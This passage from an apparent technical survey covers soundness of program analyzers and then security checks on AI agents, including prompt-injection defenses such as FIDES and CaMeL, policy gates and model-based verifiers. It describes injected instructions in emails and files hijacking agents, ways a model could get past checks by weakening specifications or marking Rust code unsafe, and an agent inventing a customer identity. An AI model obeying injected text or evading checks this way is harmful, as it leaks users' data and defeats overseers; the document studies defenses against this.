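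Analyzers use backward rules to improve precision by narrowing an operand's range once they know something about the result. One line of MOPSA's backward rule for multiplication mistakenly used interval addition, probably because somebody had copied it from another rule, and this made MOPSA miss an error.

| Study | Analyzers tested | Distinct problems | Soundness problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuoq and colleagues | Frama-C | 50 | not counted separately |
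| Klinger and colleagues | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Kaindlstorfer and colleagues | 8 | 24 | 16 |

Fleischmann, Kaindlstorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint-Based Test Oracles for Program Analyzers*, found 30 soundness and precision problems in 11 analyzers. They generated programs from formulas so that whether a program can fail depends on whether its formula has a solution.

The table probably overstates the share of analyzer bugs that are soundness bugs. Kaindlstorfer and colleagues prioritized soundness problems in analyzers that are imprecise by design, because developers are less likely to fix imprecision there. Still, they found soundness problems in seven of eight mature tools. None of these studies compared an analyzer before and after tuning, so they can't show how much risk a gain in precision adds.

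### Value tracking in the Linux kernel

The eBPF verifier has a longer record because researchers have checked successive kernel versions. Their tool, Agni, translates the verifier's value-tracking C code into formulas, and a solver then searches for a real result that the verifier's description would leave out. Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) report in *Fixing Latent Unsound Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier* that Agni found 27 previously unknown bugs in 16 kernel versions. Unrelated patches later fixed these bugs.

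Testing has found more bugs in the eBPF verifier. In *Validating the eBPF Verifier via State Embedding*, Sun and Su (2024) took programs that the verifier had accepted and inserted checks based on values from real executions. If the verifier can't confirm that its own descriptions cover these values, it has a bug. In one month they found 15 previously unknown logic bugs, two of which could let a local user gain higher privileges. The tool in *Finding Correctness Bugs in eBPF Verifier* (2024) found 11 previously unknown vulnerabilities in eBPF, six of them correctness bugs in the verifier.

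Agni also revealed six unsound rules that did no harm, covering the bitwise operations "and", "or" and "xor" at two widths. After every instruction, the verifier runs a shared step that uses each description of a register to tighten the others, so the six rules never received the inputs that would have made them fail. Shachnai and colleagues worried that a later change to the shared step could expose the mistakes.

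Kernel developers changed that step several times, and the added precision made the verifier more complex and harder to check. The Linux Plumbers Conference's *Agni* slides show that Agni's proofs took 2.5 hours for kernel 4.14, 36 hours for 5.19 and several weeks for 6.4, and never finished for 6.5 to 6.8.

Shachnai and colleagues then repaired the six rules so that each was sound by itself. This let Agni prove each rule and the shared step separately, because two sound steps in sequence are also sound. According to the Linux Plumbers Conference (2024), most proofs now take minutes, and Agni runs regularly on new kernel versions.

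However, these proofs didn't constrain what the verifier did on impossible branches. They established that if a real value fits the descriptions before a branch, it still fits the descriptions afterward on the branch it takes. No real value takes an impossible branch, so the condition holds there whatever the verifier does. Vishwanathan and colleagues trace the contradictory intervals described earlier, such as [15, 10], to this gap, which caused false rejections but didn't let unsafe programs through.

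Agni also checks only value tracking. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) reports that nobody had yet formally investigated the soundness of the whole verifier, citing the verifier's size and how much its code changes in every kernel release.

### More precision from simpler code

A more precise rule can also be simpler. *Improved Tristate Multiplication With Formalization in Rocq* (Edamana, Kurur and Cheramangalath, 2026) improves the verifier's multiplication of tristate numbers, in which x marks an unknown bit. For example, multiplying 11 (binary for 3) by x1, which is 1 or 3, gives 3 or 9.

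The old rule added 0011 to the partial product 0xx0. The two unknown bits come from the same bit of x1, so they are always equal, but the rule treated them as independent and returned xxx1, which covers all eight odd numbers up to 15. The new rule calculates the sum with the unknown bit set to 0 and again with it set to 1. It gets 0011 and 1001 and merges them into x0x1, which covers only 1, 3, 9 and 11.

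For 8-bit numbers, the new rule gives the tightest possible description in 76% of cases, compared with 22% for the old one. It has been part of Linux since version 6.18. Edamana and colleagues used the proof assistant Rocq to prove it sound for numbers of any length, whereas an earlier solver-based proof covered only 8-bit numbers. They also proved a modified version of the C code correct. Their tools can't handle the way the kernel's code passes tristate numbers between functions, so the kernel's own version could still contain an implementation bug.

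### A hole in Rust's type rules

Rust has a soundness problem in the rules themselves. When a function takes a reference to another reference, the compiler assumes inside that function that the inner reference lasts at least as long as the outer one, because no reference may outlive its value. The compiler is supposed to check this condition at every call to the function.

Rust also lets a program convert a function to a slightly different type. Some conversions replace the argument type that implied the condition with one that doesn't. The compiler then stops checking the condition, but the function's body still relies on it. A program without any unsafe code can therefore treat a short-lived reference as a permanent one and use it after the memory it points to has been freed.

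Rust's developers have known about this hole, issue 25860, since 2015. In a forum post titled *Soundness Concern*, a developer reports that the hole made colleagues uneasy about choosing Rust, partly because nobody knew how much existing code it affected. It also weakens the case for concentrating on the parts of a program marked `unsafe`, as reviewers often do.

The fix depends on a rewrite of the *trait solver*, the part of the compiler that works out which types support which operations. *Enabling the next-generation trait solver on nightly* (lcnr, 2026) announced in August that nightly builds now used the new solver by default. Removing the old solver will let the team fix the remaining unsound parts of the type system, so the hole was still open then.

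The new solver can also accept more programs. When a proof that a type supports an operation leads back to its own starting point, the old solver fails, but the new one can provisionally assume the conclusion and accept it if nothing else remains to prove. So far, the team allows this only for a few built-in traits (Alden, 2026, *Rust's next-generation trait solver*). The developers are fairly sure that extending it is safe, but they are moving slowly because the type system's soundness depends on getting this right.

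### Proving the whole analyzer correct

In 2015 Jacques-Henri Jourdan, Xavier Leroy and colleagues presented Verasco, an analyzer for run-time errors in C that they had proved sound in Coq (now Rocq). Coq generates the executable analyzer from the same definitions used in the proof, so the proof covers the implementation as well as the theory.

Verasco also addresses the assumption that the analyzer and the compiler interpret C the same way. Cuoq and colleagues point out that the two may differ, and that the compiled program is what has to be safe. Verasco shares a formal definition of C with CompCert, a compiler that also has a machine-checked proof, so if Verasco finds no errors, the guarantee extends to the code that CompCert produces. But Cuoq and colleagues didn't expect the safety-critical industry to adopt such analyzer-compiler bundles widely, since companies prefer to replace one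 step of their process at a time.

Proving Verasco sound meant giving up speed and precision. Its developers tried it only on small programs, and it was slow, partly because it stored numbers as lists of bits instead of using the processor's own arithmetic. It doesn't support recursion or dynamic memory allocation. It combines several domains, including intervals and linear inequalities, but has no equivalent of Astrée's ellipsoid domain for digital filters. The development takes about 34,000 lines of Coq, and anyone who adds a domain has to prove that domain sound.

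### Checking each result

Checking the loop invariants an analyzer finds takes less work than proving the analyzer itself correct. Dafny's verifier checks invariants from a language model in the same way. Suppose a bug in widening produced [0, 30] for the loop that counts from 0 to 40. Applying the loop body once more would give [1, 31], which doesn't fit inside [0, 30], so the check would fail.

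Verasco uses this method internally. Its widening operator needs no proof because proved code checks the final invariant. For linear inequalities, an unproved library does the calculations and returns certificates that proved code checks.

*Validating Concurrent Correctness Witnesses with Ghosts by Thread-Modular Abstract Interpretation* (Schwarz, Ang and Mathur, 2026) describes a checker built into Goblint, an analyzer for concurrent C programs, that checks the analyzer's final results. Such a checker catches mistakes in the search for an invariant. But if it uses the same rules for individual instructions as the analyzer, it accepts whatever a faulty rule produces, so it would miss a mistake like the one in MOPSA.

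Checking the result with a different tool reduces that risk. In the verification competition for C, an analyzer can publish its invariants as a *witness*, and another tool, ideally one that works differently, tries to confirm them. The witness contains only ordinary C expressions so that many tools can read it. The second tool must then reconstruct much of the proof, and it may fail even if the result is correct.

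Schwarz and colleagues also use witnesses to gain precision. In their example, two threads increase a shared counter g, and an interval analysis can show only that g is at least 1 when the program reaches an assertion. The witness adds variables that record how far each thread has got. Goblint first checks that these variables track the threads correctly, then analyzes the stages separately and proves that g is at least 3. A wrong witness may waste time, but it can't cause a false proof as long as Goblint is sound.

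### Formal models of Rust borrowing

*A Lightweight Formalism for Reference Lifetimes and Borrowing in Rust* (Pearce, 2020) formalizes the borrowing rules for a small subset of Rust and proves that a program that passes its checks never follows a reference to memory that is no longer valid. Pearce also tested the model on over 500 billion small programs, then ran both the model and the real compiler on 2 billion programs. The comparison found one confirmed compiler bug and several possible ones.

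Pearce's core language has no functions, so it can't express the hole in Rust's type rules. He describes an earlier model by Jung and colleagues that covers much more, including concurrency and libraries with unsafe code, and has a machine-checked proof of about 17,500 lines of Coq. But that model's language is closer to the compiler's internal form than to the Rust that people write.

Neither model is part of Rust's official definition, but the Rust team is building a formal model of Polonius Alpha that the Rust Project plans to add to Rust's reference manual. Tree Borrows, published in 2025, is a related model for unsafe code.

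### Deliberate unsoundness

Many designers of analyzers don't aim for full soundness. In the 2015 manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness*, Benjamin Livshits, Manu Sridharan and colleagues argued that practically every realistic whole-program analyzer deliberately ignores some language features. In Java, for example, a program can call a method whose name it computes at run time. A sound analyzer that can't predict the name has to assume the call may reach almost any method, which can make the rest of the analysis useless.

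"In Defense of Soundiness: A Manifesto" calls an analyzer *soundy* if it handles most of a language soundly but leaves out specific, well-known features. It recommends that researchers state which features they leave out and assess the effect. The case for soundy analyzers is convincing for finding bugs or helping programmers navigate code, since a tool that misses a few errors is more useful there than one that overwhelms its users with false alarms.

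The proposal depends on documentation, and users may expect more than a tool provides. Klinger and colleagues found that three of their six analyzers worked on code a compiler had already optimized. If a program reads a variable before giving it a value, the C standard allows any behavior. The compiler may assume the value is 0, and the analyzer then reports an assertion as safe even though it could fail with another compiler. Ten of twelve professional developers judged such programs unsafe.

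Users who need a proof can't rely on just a list of omissions, because somebody has to show that the program doesn't use the omitted features. Verasco doesn't support recursion or dynamic allocation, and it can't give a clean report for a program that uses either. This works for flight-control software, which needs neither, but a similar ban on choosing methods by name at run time would exclude much ordinary Java. In the Linux kernel, a hostile author could learn from a documented omission which feature to use.

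## Checks on AI-written code and on agents' actions, 2024–2026

Rust programmers can get around a false rejection by rewriting their code, but this takes time. A language model that wrote the code can read the error message and submit another version almost at once. A false rejection then adds only some computing time, unless the model never finds a version that passes.

A sound check examines every version of a program in full, so a version accepted on the hundredth attempt is as safe as one accepted on the first. With an unsound check, each attempt is another chance for an error to get through. Suppose the check misses 5% of faulty programs and a model submits 20 different faulty programs in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one program gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Missed errors therefore matter more when machines write the code, and false rejections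 matter less, which favors a sound check even if it is fairly imprecise.

A model can also get past a sound check by changing what the check covers, for example by weakening the specification or marking Rust code as `unsafe`. King and Koutavas's Dafny system accepts only loop invariants from the model, so the model can't weaken the specification. Rust developers can set the compiler to reject all `unsafe` code.

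Models do use rejections. Of the four models in Gu and colleagues' study, three needed counterexamples to find a sound HardSigmoid rule. But resubmission has limits, and King and Koutavas's small models left nearly half of the test programs unproved even after training.

### Edits that fail silently

Resubmission also depends on the model detecting the error. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) studied this with 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi defined the correct result of each edit in advance, then changed the file slightly before the edit arrived, as happens when an agent works from an outdated copy. Each attempt could succeed, fail with an error message, or silently change the wrong part of the file.

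The outcome depended mostly on how the edit identified the code to change. When edits used line numbers, as in "replace lines 40 to 52", a shift of one line silently corrupted 99.1% of the files. Edits that quoted the old code and gave its replacement never changed the wrong place when an exact match was required, but only 17.6% of them succeeded on the altered files. Approximate matching raised the success rate to 97.7%, with 2.3% failing silently. The silent failure rate rose to 39.3% for edits that changed several places at once.

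Exact matching leads to frequent refusals, which a human programmer might find too irritating to tolerate. They are a minor problem for a model, which can reread the file and quote the current text. Althoubi's own tool, which refuses whenever the match is ambiguous, made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials.

Rejection is harder to recover from when the model is working as an *agent*, which calls tools in a loop to carry out a task such as booking a flight or answering email. A rejected program has not done anything yet, but an agent whose action is rejected halfway through a task may already have sent messages or moved money, and there may be no acceptable way to finish the task.

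### Labels that follow the data

Much of the work on sound checks for agents concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in data the agent will read. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the newest message in the mailbox to an outside address. If the agent obeys, it leaks the user's mail. Training and filters make this less likely but can't rule it out.

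*Information-flow control*, a computer security technique from the 1970s, attaches labels to data and restricts where labeled data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents at Microsoft with two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether data comes from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter label. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both.

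Before each tool call, ordinary program code compares the labels with a policy. One rule allows an action with serious consequences, such as a payment, only if everything that led to it is trusted. Another allows the agent to send data only to people on the data's list of readers. The check doesn't use a language model, so an injected instruction can't override it.

A language model's output is difficult to label because nobody can tell which parts of its input the model used. The safe choice is to give the output the combined labels of everything the model has read. Like merging two intervals, this over-approximates, covering every influence that occurred and many that didn't. Labels can only become stricter as the agent goes on. Once it has read one untrusted web page, everything it writes counts as untrusted, including a payment unrelated to the page. Researchers call this *label creep*,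 and it is the main source of false rejections here.

Costa and colleagues prove that confidential data can't flow directly to people who aren't allowed to read it. But an outsider who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something about the data that influenced those calls. Preventing this would essentially mean forbidding any publicly visible tool call after the agent has read anything confidential. Costa and colleagues considered that too restrictive, so they explicitly left such indirect flows out of the guarantee, much as the designers of soundy analyzers leave out certain language features.

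### FIDES: keeping untrusted data out of sight

Costa and colleagues measured the false rejections with AgentDojo, a benchmark that has 97 tasks in four simulated settings and includes planted attacks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents built on GPT-4o completed without attacks.

| Agent | Policy check | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | off | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
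| Basic | on | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES | off | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES | on | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With the check on, the basic agent completed less than half as many banking tasks as without it, and less than a quarter as many tasks in Slack, a workplace chat service. It completed nearly as many travel tasks, because the policy lets many of the tools for these tasks run on untrusted data as long as nothing confidential leaks.

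FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, loses less because it keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans the task. When a tool returns data whose label is stricter than the current one, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. For "send my top three emails to a colleague on Slack", the model calls the email tool, receives a name such as `#read_emails_0`, and passes that name to the messaging tool. It never reads the emails, so they can't influence its decision to send a message, and the call stays trusted.

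If the user wants a summary, a separate model that has no tools reads the emails and stores its summary in another variable. An injected instruction could still spoil the summary, for instance by making it empty, but it couldn't trigger a tool call.

Some tasks require giving the planning model information about what the data contains. For example, a user may want a calendar entry only if an email proposes a meeting. FIDES can restrict the separate model's answer to yes or no and pass only that answer to the planning model. It labels the answer as untrusted but also as a single bit, and a policy may accept untrusted data that is only a single bit.

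Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the basic agent and 21 on FIDES with policy checks off, and none on either with the checks on. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded three successful attacks on FIDES in that second setting, but the researchers examined these by hand and judged them harmless or wrongly scored.

Part of the remaining loss arose because GPT-4o often confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model from 2024, FIDES without the policy check came within 6.3 percentage points of the basic agent. Such losses should keep shrinking as models improve.

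Other failures will persist even with better models. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file, such as a bill, and follow the instructions in it. The file is untrusted, so the check blocks the payment. The user sees a false rejection, but the check has applied its specification correctly, because untrusted data determined the payment. In terms of Miné's three sets, S, the set of permitted behavior, leaves out something the user wants. A more precise analysis can't fix that, so somebody has to approve the bill or relax the policy.

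### CaMeL: a program written in advance

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from data more strictly. One model writes a program for the task from the user's request alone, before receiving any tool output. A second model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text when the program needs it. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy.

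*SecureClaw* (2026) compares its own system, also called SecureClaw, with an adapted version of CaMeL on all 97 AgentDojo tasks and 629 attacks. The adapted CaMeL let no attack succeed but completed only 29 tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59 and let a few attacks through. SecureClaw's developers adapted CaMeL themselves, and their changes may partly explain its result.

Some of the loss comes from missing documentation rather than from labels. The planning model writes its program in advance, so it has to know the format of each tool's output, which AgentDojo's tool descriptions leave out. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that adding the formats was necessary for reasonable results, as it had been for the original system. Each set of tools needs this documentation written only once, and adding it doesn't affect the guarantee.

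An agent that writes its program in advance still needs the policy check. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) explains that CaMeL with its policies switched off still uses two separate models but no longer checks where data flows. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a task in which the user tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every available tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose which tools ran. With the policy check off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against CaMeL running on MiMo-v2.5. Turning the check on blocked every attack, but CaMeL then completed far fewer tasks.

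The same paper presents RANDORI, a system that completes nearly as many tasks as an unprotected agent while almost no attacks succeed. The few that do resemble those that got past three other systems. In one, the user asks the agent to make a payment specified in a document that an attacker has altered. A label records where the document came from but not whether the bill in it is genuine.

### Which gains in precision kept the guarantee

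FIDES gains precision partly by labeling each field of an email separately, so an untrusted message body doesn't make the sender's address untrusted too. This is sound as long as every label is right, just as Astrée's analysis is sound as long as the sensor ranges Airbus engineers gave it are right. For the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. That is reasonable for a test, but nobody who deploys an agent has a complete list of future attacks.

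Hiding data in variables preserves the full guarantee, because the text never reaches the planning model and so can't influence it. Revealing a yes-or-no answer weakens the guarantee by a known amount, since an attacker who controls the email can choose only between two outcomes. Repeated questions add to the attacker's options, and 20 such answers allow over a million combinations. A policy that allows single-bit answers should therefore also limit their number.

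Another approach is to drop the labels of inputs that had no influence on the model's output. Costa and colleagues describe a 2024 method that looks for a smaller set of inputs that would produce a similar answer, then has the model write the answer again from that set alone. Because the model doesn't have the discarded inputs when it rewrites the answer, they can affect the final text only through the choice of which inputs to keep.

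Newer methods are meant to avoid the second run by examining the model's internals. *GIF* (2026) estimates how much a small change to each part of the input would shift the model's output. If changing a part barely shifts the output, that part carries little information, so its label might be dropped. GIF's soundness proof covers only small changes.

In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) show why that isn't enough. Suppose a customer's message leads a model to answer "approve" with 99.9% confidence. Changing the message slightly hardly affects that confidence, so the measured influence is close to zero even though the message decided the answer. This happens because the measure contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the chosen word, and this factor approaches zero as p approaches 1. Deleting the message to see whether the answer changes can also mislead, because if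 the prompt contains the same information twice, removing one copy doesn't change the answer.

Xu and colleagues instead use *attention*, which passes information between positions in the text in a transformer, the usual design for language models. They proved in Lean that an input has no influence on the output, at least for small changes, if no later position attends to it directly or through other positions. But in practice a model attends at least slightly to everything. They also proved that an input can determine the answer even if the model attends to it only faintly, so no threshold on attention can certify that an input had no influence.

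Their tool, Sightline, therefore offers a statistical guarantee. It learns from labeled examples which patterns of attention indicate real use, then sets its threshold so that it misses at most a chosen share of real influences on average. On prompts from open-source programs, with the limit set at 1%, it removed between 43.9% and 65.6% of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. In a test with an AgentDojo agent and a limit of 5%, it removed half of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the real influences. None of the 34 tool calls that carried out an attack got past the policy.

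That is a useful gain in precision, but the method is no longer sound, because it can miss cases. The limit on misses also holds only if new cases resemble those used to set the threshold. An attacker who knows about Sightline would look for inputs that don't, and results on 34 attack calls designed before Sightline existed are not enough to establish how well it would resist such an attacker.

*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES with NeuroTaint, a tool that uses the meaning of the text in an agent's run record to trace influence. In 140 scenarios where untrusted data had no effect on the final action, FIDES wrongly reported an influence in 94 and NeuroTaint in 1. In another 14 scenarios, with several sources on the same topic, NeuroTaint was wrong in all 14 and FIDES in 9. In 40 cases where data influenced an action only through the agent's decisions, FIDES missed 23 and NeuroTaint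 missed 3. FIDES's guarantee does not cover this kind of flow, and NeuroTaint has no proof that it catches all such cases.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports simulations in which label creep also depended strongly on the number of agents and how tools were distributed among them. Good design reduced label creep but couldn't prevent it, because labels only accumulate. Someone eventually has to remove a label deliberately, which is called *declassification* for confidential data and *endorsement* for untrusted data.

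People can make these decisions, but they tire of frequent requests and start approving them without thinking. *APPA* (2026) has the model suggest how to continue after a block, while separate, trusted code decides whether the suggestion is authorized. As with the proofs in BCF, a bad suggestion wastes time but can't grant the agent a permission.

### When the facts themselves are uncertain

The policies above assume that every label is certain, but a company may rely on a classifier to find personal data in a file, or on a tool to redact it, and both sometimes fail. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues compute an upper limit on the probability that an action breaks the policy, and let the agent proceed only if that limit is low enough.

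In their example, an agent removes sensitive data from file a, combines the result with file b, and sends everything to an outside company. File a is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file b with probability 0.2, and the removal fails with probability 0.1. The message leaks data if a is sensitive and the removal fails, or if b is sensitive.

If the three events are independent, a leak through file a has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the total is

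0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

But they may not be independent. The removal tool may fail on the kind of data that a contains, and the leak through a can then have a probability as high as 0.1, the smaller of 0.9 and 0.1. The two leaks may also never occur together, in which case their probabilities add up to 0.3. A company that blocks any action with a leak probability of 0.3 or more would wrongly allow this one if it assumed independence.

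Finding the exact worst case requires checking every combination of true and false values for the facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues track only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. They proved that the resulting limit is never below the exact worst case. As in abstract interpretation, the simplification can cause false rejections but can't understate the risk.

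They tested the method on records of agents' work, 197 from one benchmark and 377 from another, leaving out those too complex for the exact calculation. At thresholds of 20%, 50% and 80%, it blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was too high, and at least 98.3% of the actions it blocked were too risky by that measure. Random sampling that assumed independence caught only 60% of the risky actions in one of these tests. The method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per record on average.

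These figures show that the limit stays close to the exact worst case, but not that it predicts real leaks. Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the classifiers' probabilities at random, and the worst case can be far above the true risk, by a margin that grows as an agent handles more files. If an agent merges 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case limit is 100%, but the risk would be about 64% if the files were independent. On long tasks, the limit can therefore approach 100% and block almost everything.

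Knowing how the facts are related can lower the limit, just as an analyzer can be more precise when it uses octagons, which relate pairs of variables, instead of intervals. If the two leaks in the example tend to occur together, the limit falls from 30% to 28%. But the relationship is another assumption that has to be correct.

The method also assumes that an attacker can't affect how often the tools fail. If an attacker can write text that a classifier reliably misclassifies, the classifier's measured error rate no longer holds, and the proof no longer applies.

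### Gates for written rules

Agents must also follow many rules that are unrelated to where data comes from, such as an airline's ban on refunding certain tickets. Often such a rule appears only in the model's instructions, and the booking tool cancels any existing reservation without checking the rule. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures on 50 simulated airline tasks left the database in the wrong state without any error message.

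Gates are short pieces of ordinary code that run before a tool changes the database. Each gate reads the proposed call and the current records, applies one rule, and either lets the call through or rejects it with a reason. With four gates added, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repetition with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks it completed in all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%.

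The gates raised the success rate because a forbidden change usually made the task fail. In one task, the user makes a false claim to get a cancellation that the rules don't allow. The cancellation gate checks the booking record instead of relying on the claim. Agents with the gates handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 runs, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16.

Reddy and colleagues also compared each rejected call with a correct solution of the task, which gives a direct count of false rejections for their four gates and one other candidate.

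| Rule | Calls rejected | False rejections |
|---|---|---|
| The reservation must qualify for cancellation | 161 | 0 |
| The agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 20 |
| Baggage changes must respect the allowance | 42 | 40 |
| Limits on basic-economy tickets (not in the final four) | 18 | 3 |
| The number of passengers can't change | 9 | 0 |

The baggage gate, though as deterministic as the others, was wrong 95% of the time because its code didn't express the airline's rule. Tuning it means correcting the specification, and comparing gates' rejections with known correct solutions is a practical way to find which gates need this correction.

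A gate stops every call that breaks its rule as written, but it can't make the agent complete the task. In task 39, the agent kept running into a gate, never found a plan that the rules allowed, and failed all five attempts. A machine author can resubmit as often as it likes, but that only helps if it changes the part that caused the rejection.

The guarantee does not hold when a gate's own code fails with an error, because the system then lets the call through to avoid false rejections from faulty gates. BCF instead refuses to load a program if anything goes wrong with the proof. Blocking calls on errors would make the airline gates sound for their rules, but it would also cause some more false rejections.

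The same gates also raised the success rate of a stronger model, GPT-5.2, from 61.2% to 71.6%, though Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat that test, and the gates seem to have made results worse on three tasks. Gates brought no improvement in a simulated shop whose tools already enforce their own rules.

Althoubi's verifier for shell commands shows how a gate can treat exact and uncertain checks differently. Before an agent runs a command, the verifier uses the shell to check its syntax, confirms that the program exists, and compares the options with those in the program's help text. On 9,930 commands, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and rejected 198 of the 1,986 valid ones (10.0%).

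All 198 false rejections came from the options check, which relies on help texts that are incomplete and that the verifier can misread. For example, it might reject `--colour`, a British spelling that `grep` accepts. The other two checks rejected no valid command and caught half of the invalid ones. Althoubi had used the same two tests to confirm that those commands were invalid, so their perfect score on those commands is expected, though the shell does determine which syntax is valid.

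Althoubi then stopped the verifier from judging options with one dash and several letters, which are often ambiguous. False rejections fell to 7.0%, and the share of errors caught stayed the same. But the benchmark contained no invalid options of that form, so it couldn't have revealed a drop in detection. A real agent might invent one, and the verifier would let it through. His other remedy, in which the exact checks block a command but a suspect option only produces a warning, is safer to generalize.

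### When a language model is the gate

Some rules are too vague to check with a few lines of code, so many systems use a language model instead. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) measured such a verifier on simulated customer service. After the agent finished, the same model read up to eight of the last messages and decided whether the task was complete, without access to the database.

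In the shop tasks, the verifier rejected 83 of 137 incorrect results and 16 of 92 correct ones. In a smaller airline test, it rejected 25 of 41 incorrect results and 7 of 17 correct ones. It therefore made both false acceptances and false rejections, whereas a sound check makes only false rejections. In the shop tasks, it accepted 48 incorrect results as finished work and at most 76 correct ones, so at least 38% of the results it accepted were incorrect.

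Such a verifier can still be worth having. It cut wrong results accepted as complete from 57% to 21% of all shop runs, for less than a cent per run. But it ran after any refunds or cancellations had gone through, so it could not prevent them, and the agent got no chance to try again.

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) had a model-based verifier check each proposed action before the agent took it, and let the agent revise rejected proposals. They used two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, in 2,970 runs. The verifier and an added planning step multiplied token use (tokens are the units of text a model processes) by 2.0 to 2.8. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule.

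Agents' inability to recover from a rejection was only part of the cause. Runs with verifier rejections but no tool errors succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither, so these models mostly failed even without rejections or tool errors. The system accepted an agent's last proposal after three rejections in a row, but this had little effect because it happened in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier.

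Sah and colleagues report that the verifier stopped up to 94% of forbidden proposals. But in the shop tasks with GPT-OSS-20B, almost every successful run still broke a rule, so the verifier must have missed many violations. Most of them involved invented identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a user hesitated to give personal details, and the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postal code 12345. The simulated shop accepted this, and the agent completed the task on an account the user had never identified.

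A model that reads the conversation can easily overlook an invented customer number, because it looks like a real one. Sah and colleagues propose a deterministic gate to reject any identifier that doesn't appear earlier in the session. They haven't tested it, but ordinary code could enforce the rule exactly by searching the session's records.

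## Which conditions of the earlier successes hold for AI outputs

Astrée's designers brought 1,200 false alarms down to none and kept the guarantee. By analogy, a sound check that rejects too many of an AI system's outputs might only need the same kind of tuning. How far the analogy holds depends on the conditions that made the tuning work at Airbus. Six of them mattered most:

- The specification came with the language. Nobody had to write down that a divisor mustn't be 0.
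- The programs formed a narrow family.
- The designers started from a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that its alarms were false.
- One cause explained many alarms.
- Experts could extend the analyzer when its settings weren't enough.
- Nobody was trying to get a faulty program past it.

The table sets these conditions against four kinds of AI output.

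| Condition | Code in a fixed language | Tool calls under a written policy | Commands to a modeled machine | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made specification | for run-time errors | no | no, but a few numerical limits may do | no |
| Narrow family | if the author accepts restrictions | yes | yes | no |
| Alarms presumed false | only on older code | where good past cases exist | where the machine has a long record | rarely |
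| One cause, many alarms | yes | yes | probably | partly |
| Experts can extend the check | yes | yes | yes | the policy, but not a proof of the translation |
| Nobody works against it | no | no | depends on who sends the commands | no |

### Code, tool calls and machinery

Code is the AI output closest to the Airbus case. The rules of C or Rust already define memory errors, so a checker for them needs no further specification, though someone still has to write one by hand to check whether the code does what the user wanted. A language model can write any kind of program, so its output isn't a narrow family by itself. But a company that has a model write its code can forbid whatever the checker handles badly, such as recursion, whereas the Astrée team had to analyze the code as it was. Such restrictions could replace much of the work of designing new abstract domains.

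New code has no service record, so nobody can presume that an alarm about it is false. At Airbus, though, that presumption only guided the search for what caused the alarms. Developers of a checker for AI-written code could tune it on software that has run for years. The reduction in false alarms should carry over to AI-written code as long as it resembles the code the models were trained on.

Tool calls form an even narrower family than flight-control code, because an agent has a fixed list of tools with a few arguments each. The weak point is the specification. Of the 63 false rejections that Reddy and colleagues counted in their airline tests, 40 came from a single gate with a misstated baggage rule. One cause again explained most of the false rejections, and they could find it because every simulated task had a known correct solution. A real airline could instead use past bookings that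 its staff handled properly. The last condition clearly fails, because attackers plant instructions in the data that agents read.

For machinery, the check needs a model of how the machine responds. Take a tank that overflows above 10 meters. A pump raises the level by u meters in the next minute, a drain lowers it by between 0.1 and 0.3, and the gauge may be off by 0.05. If the gauge reads m, the highest possible level a minute later is

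m + 0.05 + u − 0.1.

A gate that keeps this at or below 10 accepts u only up to 10.05 − m. When the reading m is 9.9, the limit is 0.15, so the gate rejects u = 0.2. If the drain is actually removing 0.25, that is a false rejection, because the level can't pass 9.9 even with u = 0.2. A flow meter that narrows the drain's range to between 0.2 and 0.3 raises the limit on u to 0.25, which removes the false rejection without weakening the guarantee.

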